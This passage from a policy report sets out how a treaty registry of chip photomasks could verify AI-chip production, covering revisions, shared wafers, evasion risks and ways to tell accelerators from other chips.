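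Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that their system relies on accurate data. They expect the United States and Russia to keep honest warhead inventories for their own sake, because errors could lead to a lost weapon and a fake second database would be hard to maintain. Foundries have a weaker version of this incentive, since a factory that lost track of its masks would ruin its customers' wafers. Inspectors should therefore take entries from the software that runs production wherever they can, rather than from forms that staff fill in for the treaty. A factory could still keep a second, false set of records, but they would have to match its machine logs, purchase orders and shipping records.

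### Who may read the files

Full disclosure would make inspection easiest, because inspectors would have every layout on their own computers and could search for AI chips, compare new designs with old ones and return to files years later. But they would also hold the industry's most valuable collection of trade secrets. According to nacicankaya, Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 for allegedly stealing TSMC's 2-nanometre process secrets, and investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from screens. An agency with staff from rival governments would probably protect secrets less well than TSMC does.

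In an escrow, companies would deposit encrypted files with a third party. The treaty could split the key so that, for example, American and Chinese officials had to act together to open a file. The evidence would survive even if a company later claimed to have lost its copy. But either government could refuse to open a file that might embarrass it, unless the treaty let a court or a third keyholder overrule the refusal.

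Philippe and colleagues use "escrow" for a weaker arrangement, in which only the root becomes public and the data stays with whoever declared it. If a company refused to open its commitment, inspectors could not read the file. A treaty that relied on this arrangement would have to treat refusal as a violation.

Inspectors could also read the files at the factory. They would choose entries, watch staff open them on a computer with no outside connection, and leave with only the result. This would protect the foundry's correction recipes, which an expert could partly reconstruct from mask data. The inspectors would need their own trusted software on that computer, because the factory could otherwise display a false result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that firms document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain.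 If masks were among those components, inspectors could compare those records with the registry files during the same visit.

Companies would object least to filing commitments alone, but commitments deter false filings only if companies expect some to be opened. If ten of the year's entries are false and inspectors open a random 5% of all entries, they have about a 40% chance of opening at least one false entry. Opening 20% raises the chance to 89%, but with 19,000 mask sets a year that means 3,800 openings. Inspectors would also have to recognise that a file was false, probably by comparing it with the mask. Inspectors should choose which entries to open, since a company would rather start with its least sensitive designs or the ones it filed honestly.

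The best arrangement is probably for inspectors to read the administrative fields of every entry, have escrowed layouts for any design close to the treaty's definition of an AI chip, and open a random sample of the rest at the factory. The public would see only the daily root.

### Layout registration under existing law

The United States has registered chip layouts since 1985, under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which Congress passed to stop companies from copying each other's chips. The Act protects a "mask work", meaning the series of images that make up a chip's layers and not the physical photomasks, for ten years (U.S. Copyright Office, *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*).

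The U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposit of identifying material* requires the owner of a chip already on sale to deposit four chips and a picture of every layer. The chips may be defective if taking them apart would still reveal the protected design. The pictures must show the basic circuitry, magnified at least 20 times. That minimum suited the chips of 1985, but a 20-nanometre line magnified 20 times is only 400 nanometres wide, far too thin to see.

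Owners can keep trade secrets out of the deposit. For a chip on sale, they may withhold up to two of every five layers. In place of each withheld layer, they submit either a microform printout of its design data or a picture with the sensitive parts blocked out, as long as most of the picture is visible. For many chips not yet on sale, they may do this for any layer. A treaty could not allow this, because if each of the H100's 89 masks counted as a layer, Nvidia could withhold 34 of them, including any it had altered. Cryptographic commitments would protect secrets better, because Nvidia could commit to all 89 patterns without showing any.

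Some of the American rules are worth copying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an owner cannot correct a completed registration and can only add a document to the file. Each version of a chip generally gets one registration, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Regulations*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims of Protection in Mask Works; Gate Arrays* (1991) made an exception for gate arrays, which share a standard base and differ in their later layers. As JD Supra's *Understanding Mask Work* explains, anyone who wants to see a deposit must request an appointment, view it at the office in Washington and make no copies. Litigation or a court order can also open a deposit to inspection.

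Registration under the Act is voluntary. An owner who fails to apply within two years of first selling a chip loses protection but breaks no law. A treaty would need a stricter rule, such as a ban on using any unregistered mask. A false deposit under the Act mostly hurts the owner, because it leaves the chip actually sold unprotected. American courts can therefore accept a certificate as initial evidence of the facts in it. Under a treaty, a false entry could hide a banned chip, so inspectors could not trust entries as much.

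Few companies now register. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1986) counts 916 registrations in the registry's first fiscal year, and the Office's *Annual Report 2002* gives 508 for that year. By 2019 registrations had fallen to 20. The fee is only $150, so cost is unlikely to be the reason. The Act lets competitors copy a layout to analyse it and use what they learn in an original design, which may make protection seem less worthwhile.

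China registers many more chip layout designs than the United States. The table compares American registrations, from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2019* and its reports for 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with certificates from China's intellectual property office, in CNIPA's *Table 10 Statistics on Registration of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuit* (2026). The American figures are for years ending in September.

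| Year | US registrations | Chinese certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 6,614 |
| 2020 | 28 | 11,727 |
| 2022 | 41 | 9,106 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11,316 |
| 2024 | 2 | 10,608 |
| 2025 | 7 | 10,302 |

Part of the gap may come from the law, since China gives an unregistered layout no exclusive right, while the United States protects a chip for up to two years before its owner must register. Chinese applications peaked at 20,353 in 2021 and fell to 11,482 in 2025. Domestic applicants filed all but 22 of the 2025 applications, according to CNIPA's annual table, *集成电路布图设计登记申请发证年度状况*, so even China's registry would be a poor guide to foreign companies' AI chips. But its office already issues about 10,000 certificates a year, comparable to the number of mask sets a worldwide registry might receive, so the clerical work looks manageable. Checking the entries would need many more people, most of them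 engineers.

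## Recording revised and derivative chips

Few chips go on sale with exactly the masks their makers first ordered. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on integrated-circuit projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The overwhelming majority went through several versions, or spins, before production. Each revised version, called a respin, needs some or all of its masks made again.

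The 5% figure may be too low for the industry as a whole, because many of the 320 respondents in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* work on processors and AI accelerators, which are presumably harder to get right than a sensor chip. Harry Foster of Siemens puts the historical rate of first-time success at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. But even at 30%, most products needed at least one revision, so a registry would have to treat revisions as routine.

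### Why the masks change

A chip's lower layers form its transistors, and its upper layers are the metal wiring that connects them. Engineers prefer to fix faults by changing only the wiring, because they can then keep most of the masks. Some faults need a base respin, which changes the transistor layers and usually the wiring above them.

Designers prepare for revisions before the first tape-out by scattering spare circuits around the chip. If a fault appears later, they reroute the wiring to use some of the spares. Siemens' *A cure for ECO headaches?* describes a more flexible kind of spare, a filler cell that can become an inverter, a buffer or another simple circuit depending on its internal metal connections. The chip designer Wadhwa warns that such cells may also need a new mask for the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the metal.

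Engineers call each revised version a stepping and usually label it with a letter and a number. According to the journalist Shilov, Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had 500 bugs and went through around a dozen steppings, five of them base respins. He says a stepping usually takes about three months, from identifying the problem to producing the new chip.

A smaller chip, the RP2350 microcontroller, has a better-documented history. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company went from stepping A2 to A4 by changing only metal layers. The new wiring fixed a current leak and replaced the boot ROM, the permanent program that runs when the chip starts. Raspberry Pi did not fix some other faults because that would have meant reimplementing the whole design. It made A3 to test some of the fixes and never offered it to chip customers, but planned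 to use about 30,000 A3 chips in its own circuit boards. A registry that listed only the versions on general sale would have omitted A3.

Nvidia changed a mask for its Blackwell accelerator in 2024 to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "there were no functional changes necessary", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*. Shilov says the change affected the top metal layers and the bumps that connect the die to its package.

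A foundry can also change a mask without changing the layout. If it improves the correction recipe for one layer, the new mask carries slightly different shapes that should print the same circuit. The company's commitment to the layout would stay the same, but the commitment to that mask's data would change. Inspectors need both commitments, because with only the mask data they could mistake the new mask for a new chip, and with only the layout they would not know that the factory had a new mask.

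Derivative chips are designed to share their lower layers. The start-up Taalas makes an AI chip, the HC1, with the weights of a single AI model built into the silicon. To switch to a new release or a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers, and it can go from weights to working cards in two months, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Ten models on the same base would therefore mean ten products that differed in only two layers. The method may spread, since the chipmaker AMD is buying Taalas, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported in August.

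### Two versions of a 75-mask chip

Suppose a company registers a chip with 75 masks and later replaces 8 of the metal masks to fix a fault. The two versions share 67 masks. Leaving aside spares and replacements for worn masks, the registry then holds

67 + 8 + 8 = 83 mask entries

and two design entries. Each design entry lists the 75 masks for that version, so 67 mask entries appear in both lists.

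A Merkle tree handles this well. In the earlier toy example, layers with the codes 19, 42, 60 and 08 gave the root 53. Now suppose a revision changes the fourth layer's code from 08 to 11:

- 19 and 42 still give 75.
- 60 and 11 give 7 × 60 + 11 = 431, or 31.
- 75 and 31 give 7 × 75 + 31 = 556, or 56, which is the new root.

An inspector who sees the value 75 in both trees knows, without opening either file, that the two versions have the same first two layers. In the 75-mask example, the company could simply hand over all the layer codes for each version. At 32 bytes each, they would total 2,400 bytes per version. The inspector would find 67 matches and ask to see the 8 new layers.

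If the company had registered a single hash for each complete set, the inspector could tell from the two hashes that something had changed, but not how many of the 75 masks had changed. To find out, the inspector would have to open all 150 files in the two sets, and the company would have to reveal 67 unchanged layers.

The tree works only if the company reuses the old codes for unchanged files. Each code depends on a random salt, so if the company used new salts for the 67 unchanged files in the second version, all their codes would change and the chip would look completely new. The registry should therefore require the second design entry to point to the existing mask entries.

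Recording only new masks saves entries whenever a revision reuses old ones. Suppose a 75-mask chip had a history like that of Sapphire Rapids, with an original version, five base respins that replaced every mask, and six metal-only changes that replaced 8 masks each. The registry would need 6 × 75 + 6 × 8 = 498 mask entries. Registering all 12 versions as separate sets would take 900, 402 of them duplicates.

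Shared masks also create a loophole. The company in the example has two choices for each of 8 layers, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and it has declared only two of them. Most of the other 254 would not work, because the wiring on neighbouring layers has to line up. But a company could deliberately design two permitted versions whose masks could be combined to make a third, prohibited chip. Every mask would have a valid entry, but the chip would be undeclared. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the masks used on each wafer all matched a single complete design entry.

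### Wafers finished later with different metal

Factories sometimes stop wafers partway through and finish them later. Intel benefited from this in January 2011, when it found that a circuit in its Cougar Point chipset could wear out and disable some of a computer's disk connections. The flaw was only in the upper metal layers, so Intel could use corrected masks to finish many chips already in production, according to The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011). Intel announced the fault on 31 January and expected to ship corrected chips by the end of February, much faster than the three months that Shilov gives as usual.

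A half-made wafer can still become different products. A factory could print the transistor layers under one design entry, store the wafers for a year, and finish them as another product. For each lot (a batch of wafers that moves through the factory together), the registry should record which masks have printed it, where it stopped, how many wafers it holds and which design entry the factory intends to complete. If the factory later splits the lot between two versions, each part needs its own record. FabTime (2022), a newsletter for factory managers, advises factories to report lots on hold separately from inactive lots, so some of this information should already exist.

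Inspectors could then check that the numbers add up. Every wafer with finished transistor layers must have received one version's metal, gone to scrap or stayed in storage:

base wafers = version 1 + version 2 + scrapped + held

Suppose the shared masks have printed 1,000 wafers. The factory reports 600 finished as version 1, 300 as version 2 and 20 scrapped, so 80 should be in storage. If inspectors count only 50, 30 wafers are missing. At 60 dies per wafer, that is up to 1,800 chips. The factory may have made a clerical error, finished the wafers with an unregistered mask or sent them elsewhere.

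Sending half-made wafers to another factory may be the most serious possibility. The upper wiring is coarser than the transistor layers, so an older factory might be able to finish wafers it could not have started. A treaty would have to treat a shipment of half-made wafers as a shipment of chips. It would also need an inventory of such wafers on the day it took effect, because otherwise a factory could claim that any unexplained wafer predated the treaty.

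The finished chips provide another check. When Intel moved Cougar Point from stepping B2 to B3, the revision number that a computer reads from the chip changed from 04h to 05h, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shipping Revised Cougar Point Next Week*. If a lot is recorded as B3 but its chips return 04h, someone used the wrong masks or filed the wrong record. This check would catch mistakes better than cheating, because a cheater could put the expected number in an altered chip. To detect such a chip, inspectors would have to open a few chips and compare the metal with the registered layout.

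### When a change needs fresh review

The registry should record every new mask, but inspectors don't need to review every revision. The treaty could require a review after any change, after a change to named layers, or only when the company declares that the chip's function has changed. In the table below, the named layers are the ones that form the transistors.

| Change | Any change | Transistor layers | Declared function |
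|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Cougar Point fix | Review | No review | No review |
| Nvidia's Blackwell yield fix | Review | No review | No review |
| Raspberry Pi's new boot ROM | Review | No review | Depends on how the treaty defines function |
| A new AI model on Taalas' chip | Review | No review | Review only if the declaration names the model |
| A new correction recipe for the same layout | Review | No review | No review |

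Reviewing every change would keep companies from disputing which changes need review, but it would be expensive. If 10,000 versions arrived each year and each took an engineer a week, the registry would need about 220 engineers. Companies would also lose sales while they waited. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter after its fix. At $3 billion, each week of delay would have held back about $230 million. Small companies might leave security faults unfixed to avoid another review.

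A rule based on named layers would be easy for engineers to follow, because their software can already restrict a late change to chosen layers. Cadence, which sells chip design software, gives the example of rerouting a design on only its first three metal layers. But if the rule named only the transistor layers, every change in the table would avoid review, including a switch to a completely different AI model. Naming the metal layers too would bring back most of the burden of reviewing every change. The treaty would also have to say which group the contact layer belongs to.

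Relying on a company's own description of what a revised chip does would be the easiest option, but it would give the least protection. Intel told customers that B3, a revision of its Cougar Point chipset, had "only a minor metal layer change" with no functional effect. According to AnandTech's *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, the fix removed the voltage from one transistor. Intel's description was reasonable, since the chip did the same job as before. But a company could use the same kind of edit to cut the power to a required safeguard and describe it in the same words.

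A small design change could also greatly increase a chip's computing power. If a treaty limited the capacity of each chip, a company might comply by leaving half of an accelerator's arithmetic units unconnected. A few new metal masks could then connect them and roughly double the chip's capacity. A sensor chip with a handful of spare circuits could not become a useful accelerator this way, because it has too few transistors.

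Inspectors should judge a chip's transistor layers once, by the most capable product that any wiring could make from them. If the chip has no required safeguard and no hardware worth unlocking, inspectors need only record later changes to the metal layers and spot-check them occasionally. They should judge the chip again if its transistor layers change. For accelerators and other chips near the treaty's limits, inspectors should examine every change to the layout. This would spare most of the industry from a review of each stepping, though not Nvidia and its competitors.

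Those reviews could be fairly quick. After a metal change, engineers already run a layout-versus-layout check to confirm that they changed only what they intended, according to an article on the industry site Design & Reuse. Inspectors could run the same check on the old and new files. Dummy fill, the extra shapes that engineers add to keep each layer flat, complicates the comparison. Rerouting a few wires can force engineers to redo the fill, and redoing it across the whole chip would hide a small edit among many harmless differences. *ECO Fill Can Rescue Your SoC Tapeout Schedule*, by Gupta and Prasad, describes software that replaces fill only near the edit, which saves masks and would make the inspectors' comparison easier to read.

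The factory could keep working during the review by registering the new masks and starting to print, with the finished wafers staying on site until inspectors approved the design. If inspectors rejected it, the company would lose those wafers, so it would have a reason to ask about a doubtful change before ordering the masks. A new correction recipe that left the layout unchanged would not need this process, provided inspectors could confirm that the new mask still matched the approved drawing.

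## Recording masks shared by several designs

Successive versions of one chip share masks because most of their layers are identical. Unrelated chips can also share masks to save money. On a multi-project wafer, the masks carry several customers' designs side by side, and each customer pays for part of the mask set. A registry that assigned each mask to only one product could not describe these shared masks or count the chips they print.

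### How a shared run works

Customers often book space on a shared wafer through an organizer. According to James (2026, *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*), MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California, pioneered shared wafers in 1981. Europractice (2026), which supports more than 600 universities and research institutes, received 753 designs for 14 foundries in 2025. Foundries also run their own services. TSMC advertises up to 10 runs, or shuttles, a month through *CyberShuttle*, and savings of up to 90% on prototypes. It reports hundreds of shared wafers and thousands of devices since 1998, which suggests roughly ten designs per run.

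Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists the dates for a 16-nanometre run. Customers had to reserve space by 23 December 2025, sign an order by 6 January and send a trial layout by 24 February. Final layouts were due on 24 March and tape-out on 7 April, with chips expected around 1 July. Before the masks are made, someone has to check the layouts against the foundry's rules and merge them into one drawing per layer. The factory then prints the whole field across each wafer, a saw separates the dies, and each customer receives its own. The schedule also gives a run number, TSMC's reference and the factory, so some of the information for a registry entry is available months before the masks are made.

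Customers usually pay by area. The table gives standard prices from Europractice for 2026.

| Process | Smallest order | Price of smallest order | Runs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 4 mm² | €110,000 | 4 |
| TSMC 16 nm, small-block service | 1 mm² | €30,592 | 2 |
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm | 4 mm² | €71,280 | 8 |
| IHP 130 nm (SG13G2) | 0.8 mm² | €5,840 | 3 |
| X-FAB 180 nm (XH018, four metal layers) | 10 mm² | €11,260 | 4 |

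Shared runs are also available on newer processes. Europractice lists two TSMC runs at 7 nanometres, MOSIS 2.0's *Offered MPW Services* lists four runs a year on Intel's 18A process, and CyberShuttle offers processes down to 2 nanometres. Inspectors therefore could not assume that shared masks were only for old or simple chips.

Most customers receive few chips. IHP, a German research institute, normally delivers 40 dies, and the foundry X-FAB delivers 50. Newer services for hobbyists and small companies vary more. According to *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design*, wafer.space supplies 1,000 dies per design, starting at $7 each, while Tiny Tapeout puts every project in a run on one chip and sends each participant one copy.

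### Several layers on one mask

A multi-layer mask saves money by holding several layers of the same design. Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* describes the usual arrangement, in which each quadrant of the plate holds one of four layers. The factory exposes one quadrant across the wafer, processes that layer, and later returns to the same plate for the next. A chip with 40 single-mask layers would need 10 plates instead of 40, and Europractice puts the saving on masks at about 60%. The saving is below 75% presumably because the customer still pays to prepare the data for every layer, as TSMC said when it announced its own service in about 2007.

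A quadrant of a full exposure field measures at most 13 by 16.5 mm, which is too small for a field-sized accelerator but large enough for a 100 mm² chiplet (a small die that works with others in one package). X-FAB's *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon* also describes a "pizza mask", which combines several projects with several layers. A mask with four layers from each of five designs would carry 20 patterns under one serial number.

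Multi-layer masks can also go out of use gradually. *Hybrid multi-layer mask* (Lin, Wu et al., 2012), a TSMC patent, describes a pilot run that uses multi-layer masks for some layers and ordinary production masks for the rest. If the pilot succeeds, the factory keeps the production masks it already has and orders them for the remaining layers. A layer may have two valid masks for a while, so the registry has to list both and record when the old one leaves service.

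### An entry for each die position

If a registry listed a shared mask under the name of its shuttle run, inspectors would not know whose chips it prints. If they rejected one design, they would have to stop the whole run or let the rejected chip through. Listing the mask under its largest customer would hide everyone else's designs. A mask can also contain no product at all. *Method and apparatus for manufacturing multiple circuit patterns* (Farrow and Waskiewicz, 2004) describes a second mask that only adds filler between the designs on a shared mask, because large blank areas can upset later polishing and etching.

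The registry should keep one entry per physical mask and attach an entry for each die position on it. Each die-position entry would list the position's corners and orientation, the layer, the customer and the registered design. On a multi-layer mask, the same design would have a position for each layer.

The organizer should also file a merged-layout record consisting of a map of all the positions and a commitment to the combined drawing. Software could cut the drawing along the declared boundaries, move each piece back to a common starting corner, undo any rotation and compare the piece with the customer's registered layout. It would also have to check that the spaces between the pieces contain only saw lanes, alignment marks, test structures and filler. Otherwise a customer and an organizer working together could hide an undeclared design there.

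A single position on a mask may hold more than one design. Europractice's TSMC customers can put several independent designs in one submission. They pay an extra $1,000 checking fee for four or more designs, and $6 for each additional die cut from the submission. If the customer will cut the designs apart, each needs its own position in the registry. A Tiny Tapeout chip stays whole, so one position with a list of contributors would be enough.

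Finally, the organizer has to report what happened to every copy. Take one lot of 25 wafers with 70 full fields each, a slightly more generous figure than the 60 dies per wafer in the earlier examples. A design that appears once per field yields

25 × 70 = 1,750 copies

before defects. The numbers below are invented, for three of the designs on such a lot.

| Design | Printed | Delivered | Destroyed | In storage |
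|---|---|---|---|---|
| University test chip, 4 mm² | 1,750 | 40 | 1,710 | 0 |
| Sensor, 25 mm² | 1,750 | 1,000 | 750 | 0 |
| Chiplet, 100 mm² | 1,750 | 50 | 1,200 | 500 |

If inspectors found only 300 chiplets in storage, 200 would be missing. They could not detect this from the customer's order for 50, because the order does not cover the other 1,700 copies.

Honest runs destroy many chips. Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues, in *Multi-Project Reticle Design and Wafer Dicing under Uncertain Demand*, explain that an ordinary wafer saw must cut all the way across, so a cut that frees one design may slice through another. Inspectors could learn from the factory's cutting plan how many copies of each design should survive. Kahng and colleagues also propose that a company with several designs on one mask print wafers ahead of demand and cut them as orders arrive. Uncut wafers would then have to count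 as stored chips. The registry should also record actual deliveries, because Europractice warns that customers on some runs may receive more chips than they ordered.

### Chiplets and accelerators

An 800 mm² accelerator nearly fills the 858 mm² exposure field. If it spans the full 26 mm width, it leaves a strip only 2.2 mm wide, before allowing for saw lanes. A tiny test chip might fit there, but another large chip would not. Accelerators of this size therefore need masks almost to themselves, which makes them hard to hide in a shared run.

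A 100 mm² chiplet takes up about 12% of the field. If an accelerator needs eight of them, the 1,750 copies from one lot would make 218 accelerators. If each matched an H100 and the work scaled perfectly, they would take about 54 days to reach the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. A single lot on a shared run could therefore matter under a strict treaty, though it would be small compared with a production cap in the millions.

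The chiplet might also appear several times in each field. Lin and Huang's *A shuttle mask layout method and a semiconductor element producing method* proposes a shared mask that gives one major design many more samples than a conventional shuttle would. With eight copies of the chiplet and a few small designs around the edge, the same lot would yield 14,000 chiplets, or 1,750 accelerators. The mask would still be labeled "shared", so the number of copies per field is a better guide to chip output than the label.

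Large positions on shared runs should be uncommon enough for inspectors to examine all of them, because a company that expected to sell its chiplet would often be better off buying its own masks. At Europractice's standard rate for GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, a 100 mm² position would cost €2.75 million, while AMD's 2016 estimate for a complete mask set at 14 or 16 nanometres was $4 million.

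Inspectors would also need to know where the chiplets go. The same compute chiplet might go into a server processor or, in greater numbers, into an accelerator, and a chiplet on its own may lack some of the features that identify an accelerator. Each chiplet's entry should therefore name the packages that will use it, and the delivery count should continue to the packaging plant.

### Printing only part of a mask

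A scanner can expose only part of a mask, using movable blades to block light from the rest. *Reticle (Photomask) Layout vs. Wafer Layout* (John, 2020) describes these blades on the machines at a university laboratory. An operator can print one pattern repeatedly across the wafer and leave the others unprinted.

A factory could turn a shared mask into a production mask for one customer by closing the blades around that customer's design. Farrow and Waskiewicz treat this as a normal use, in which the factory prints all the designs together to test them, then prints individual designs for production. In the chiplet example, exposing the whole field gives 70 copies per wafer. Closing the blades around the chiplet would give roughly 600, since a wafer has room for about that many 100 mm² dies. A 25-wafer lot would then yield 15,000 chiplets, enough for 1,875 accelerators. Inspectors might have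 expected the same mask to supply a few dozen samples.

An opaque border around a design on the mask suggests that the design is meant to be printed separately. The blades' edges are imprecise, so separate printing requires a border, which Farrow and Waskiewicz put at 50 to 300 micrometres wide at the scale of the wafer. The borders would be visible in the merged layout. A factory willing to waste some silicon could probably cheat without them, though, by spacing the exposures further apart and discarding the spoiled edges.

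The exposure program is a more direct record. UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper Reticle Layout (Advanced)* tells users to enter each image on the mask into the machine's software separately from the layout of the wafer. A program for the chiplet alone would have a smaller exposed area and around 600 exposures per wafer instead of 70, and the scanner's logs should show the same change. A factory might falsify the program and the logs, but the wafers would be harder to disguise. Inspectors could look at a few uncut wafers to see whether the full group of designs repeats across the surface or only the chiplet does.

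Multi-layer masks require partial exposure, so it is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors would have to compare the exposed area with the area declared for that mask and layer. The registry should also cap the number of wafers for each shared mask set, and the organizer could raise the cap only by filing an amendment. Some foundries already have a stricter commercial rule. X-FAB, for example, forbids volume production with shared or multi-layer masks, although Europractice allows low-volume production with multi-layer masks under certain conditions.

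### Keeping customers' designs from one another

A customer who receives a whole shared wafer also receives its competitors' chips. Factories can avoid this by delivering only separated dies, but some customers need uncut wafers for testing. *Methods for partially removing circuit patterns from a multi-project wafer* (Tseng and Wu, 2011) proposes removing other customers' circuits with a laser or a saw. *Multi-project wafer and method of making same* (Cheng, Lii and colleagues, 2013) proposes leaving the other dies in place but making them inoperable.

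Tan, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *IP protection*, suggest another method, which is to make a different version of one to three of the final masks for each owner. Each version completes that owner's chip and obscures the other designs. With four owners and three such masks each, a 50-mask set becomes 47 shared masks and 12 private ones, or 59 in total. The registry would need to list all 59, and the organizer would have to declare which positions it had altered on purpose. Otherwise an inspector would find that three of the four designs on each private mask did not match their registered layouts.

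A registry creates its own risk of leaks, since an inspector who checks one customer's design against a shared mask may see everyone else's. NW-AI Hub (2026), an American research network planning a shared run with TSMC, requires a confidentiality agreement between the user, the hub, the wafer broker and TSMC, and inspectors would become a fifth party. A Merkle tree with a branch for each die position would let the organizer reveal one customer's layout without revealing the others. When inspectors examine the physical mask, the inspection software could show only the position under review and report whether the rest matched the registry.

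### Exemptions for universities and prototypes

Universities have a reasonable case for lighter treatment because they order few chips, have small budgets and often publish their designs. An exemption limited to old processes would not help all of them, because some use advanced ones. CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service, reports that 71 Europractice users made their first prototypes at 28 nanometres or below during one project. Those prototypes fall within MIRI's definition of advanced chips.

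Exempting universities by name would be risky, because a company could fund a laboratory to order its chiplets. Exempting prototypes would be riskier, because a prototype and a product can come from the same masks. According to *Dedicated Production Runs*, an archived page from the Trusted Access Program Office, a US defence office, clients' prototype mask sets will also be used to make their production chips, in unlimited quantities. MOSIS 2.0 now has an agreement with GlobalFoundries that lets its customers move from shared runs to full production, so an exempt design could become a commercial product without any change to its layout.

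A limit on quantity would be safer. Suppose every design needs an entry, but inspectors skip the layout review if a customer receives no more than 1,000 mm² of that design in a year. A university could receive 50 dies of 20 mm² each. A cheater could receive ten 100 mm² chiplets, two more than one accelerator needs. To get enough chiplets for 218 accelerators, the cheater would need about 175 exemptions, equal to almost a quarter of the number of designs Europractice received in 2025. Inspectors would probably detect so many near-copies if they compared a random sample of exempt layouts with one another.

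The limit would only work if organizers also accounted for the copies they did not deliver. Organizers are in a good position to file these records for their customers. Europractice, for example, already collects design registrations and final layouts, and requires export-control information for some runs. If organizers did the filing, researchers would have little extra to submit, and the registry would still have an entry for every die position.

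## Telling AI accelerators from other chips

Under a ban, a production cap or a rule on safeguards, a reviewer has to decide which registered designs are AI chips. The designer may have described the chip dishonestly, so the reviewer needs evidence from the design itself.

An AI accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiply-accumulate steps (a billion when n is 1,000), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An accelerator therefore has a great many multiply-accumulate units and enough fast memory to keep them supplied with data. Many other chips have some of both, so the reviewer usually has to judge how much of each a chip has. It is best to start with the evidence that reveals least about the design and ask for more only if it is still unclear whether the chip is an AI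 accelerator.

### Die size and transistor count

A reviewer can estimate a chip's transistor count without seeing the layout. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export regulation better known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, uses this formula:

approximate count = transistors per mm² that the process can fit × die area in mm²

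If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300 mm² die counts as having 30 billion transistors, and a full 858 mm² exposure field as having about 86 billion. On a process twice as dense, a 150 mm² die counts as having 30 billion. The formula assumes that the designer packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows, so it overstates the count for most chips.

This rules out sensors, simple controllers and most other small chips. It cannot distinguish an accelerator from a large server processor, graphics chip or network switch, and it may wrongly rule out a small chiplet that will become part of a large package.

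### Floorplan and memory interfaces

A designer can provide a block-level floorplan, which is a map of the chip's main parts, without showing any circuits. On an accelerator, copies of the same compute block take up much of the die, whereas a phone processor has a mixture of general-purpose cores, graphics, camera circuits and perhaps a small AI unit. However, the designer writes the labels and could call a matrix unit a "video engine". Reviewers can at least check the sizes and repetition of the blocks against the layout.

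Memory interfaces are harder to disguise, because their contacts have to line up with the memory. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory on an H100 has 1,024 data connections, so the chip's five working stacks need 5,120. An ordinary memory channel has 64. But some graphics, network and programmable chips also use high-bandwidth memory, and some AI chips, such as Taalas' HC1, don't use it.

### Repeated arithmetic arrays

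A reviewer who has the layout can look for the multiply-accumulate units that do the arithmetic. These usually form a regular grid beside blocks of on-chip memory, and the size of the grid gives a rough estimate of the chip's capacity. US export rules measure capacity as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

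Take a grid of 128 by 128 units running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Each unit does two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, on 16-bit numbers:

128 × 128 × 2 × 1.5 billion ≈ 49 trillion operations per second

49.15 × 16 ≈ 786 TPP

Six such grids give about 4,720 TPP and seven give about 5,500. One of the US limits is 4,800, so a reviewer who miscounted by one grid could put the chip in the wrong category. The layout also doesn't show the clock speed, so the designer would have to declare it, and a laboratory could measure it.

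| Chip | Why it may look like an accelerator | Best evidence for telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics | Large die, repeated cores, fast memory, often matrix units | Capacity of the matrix units |
| Network switch | Large die with plenty of on-chip memory | Many external links and few multipliers |
| Video | Repeated arithmetic blocks | Circuits that can only do fixed video tasks |
| Phone | A built-in AI unit | Capacity of that unit |
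| Programmable logic | Large die with many multipliers | Configurable blocks across the die |
| Chiplet | It may not, because it is small | The packages that will use it |

Graphics chips are the hardest to classify because the same chip can render games and train AI models. The reviewer should classify them by capacity and ignore the name.

An owner sets the function of a programmable logic chip, or FPGA, after manufacture by loading a configuration file, usually each time the power comes on. The masks are the same whether the chip will route telephone calls or multiply matrices. Reviewers should therefore judge an FPGA by the most capable accelerator that anyone could configure on it, just as they would judge a chip's transistor layers by the most capable wiring that could be added to them.

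### Recovering the netlist

If the layout leaves doubt, inspectors could next examine the netlist, which they could request from the designer or extract from the layout themselves. Extraction is much easier from a file than from a finished chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers who start from a finished chip have to strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, join the photographs and identify every wire and transistor before they can trace the connections. Inspectors with a registered layout could start with the tracing, though they would have to check separately that the masks match that layout.

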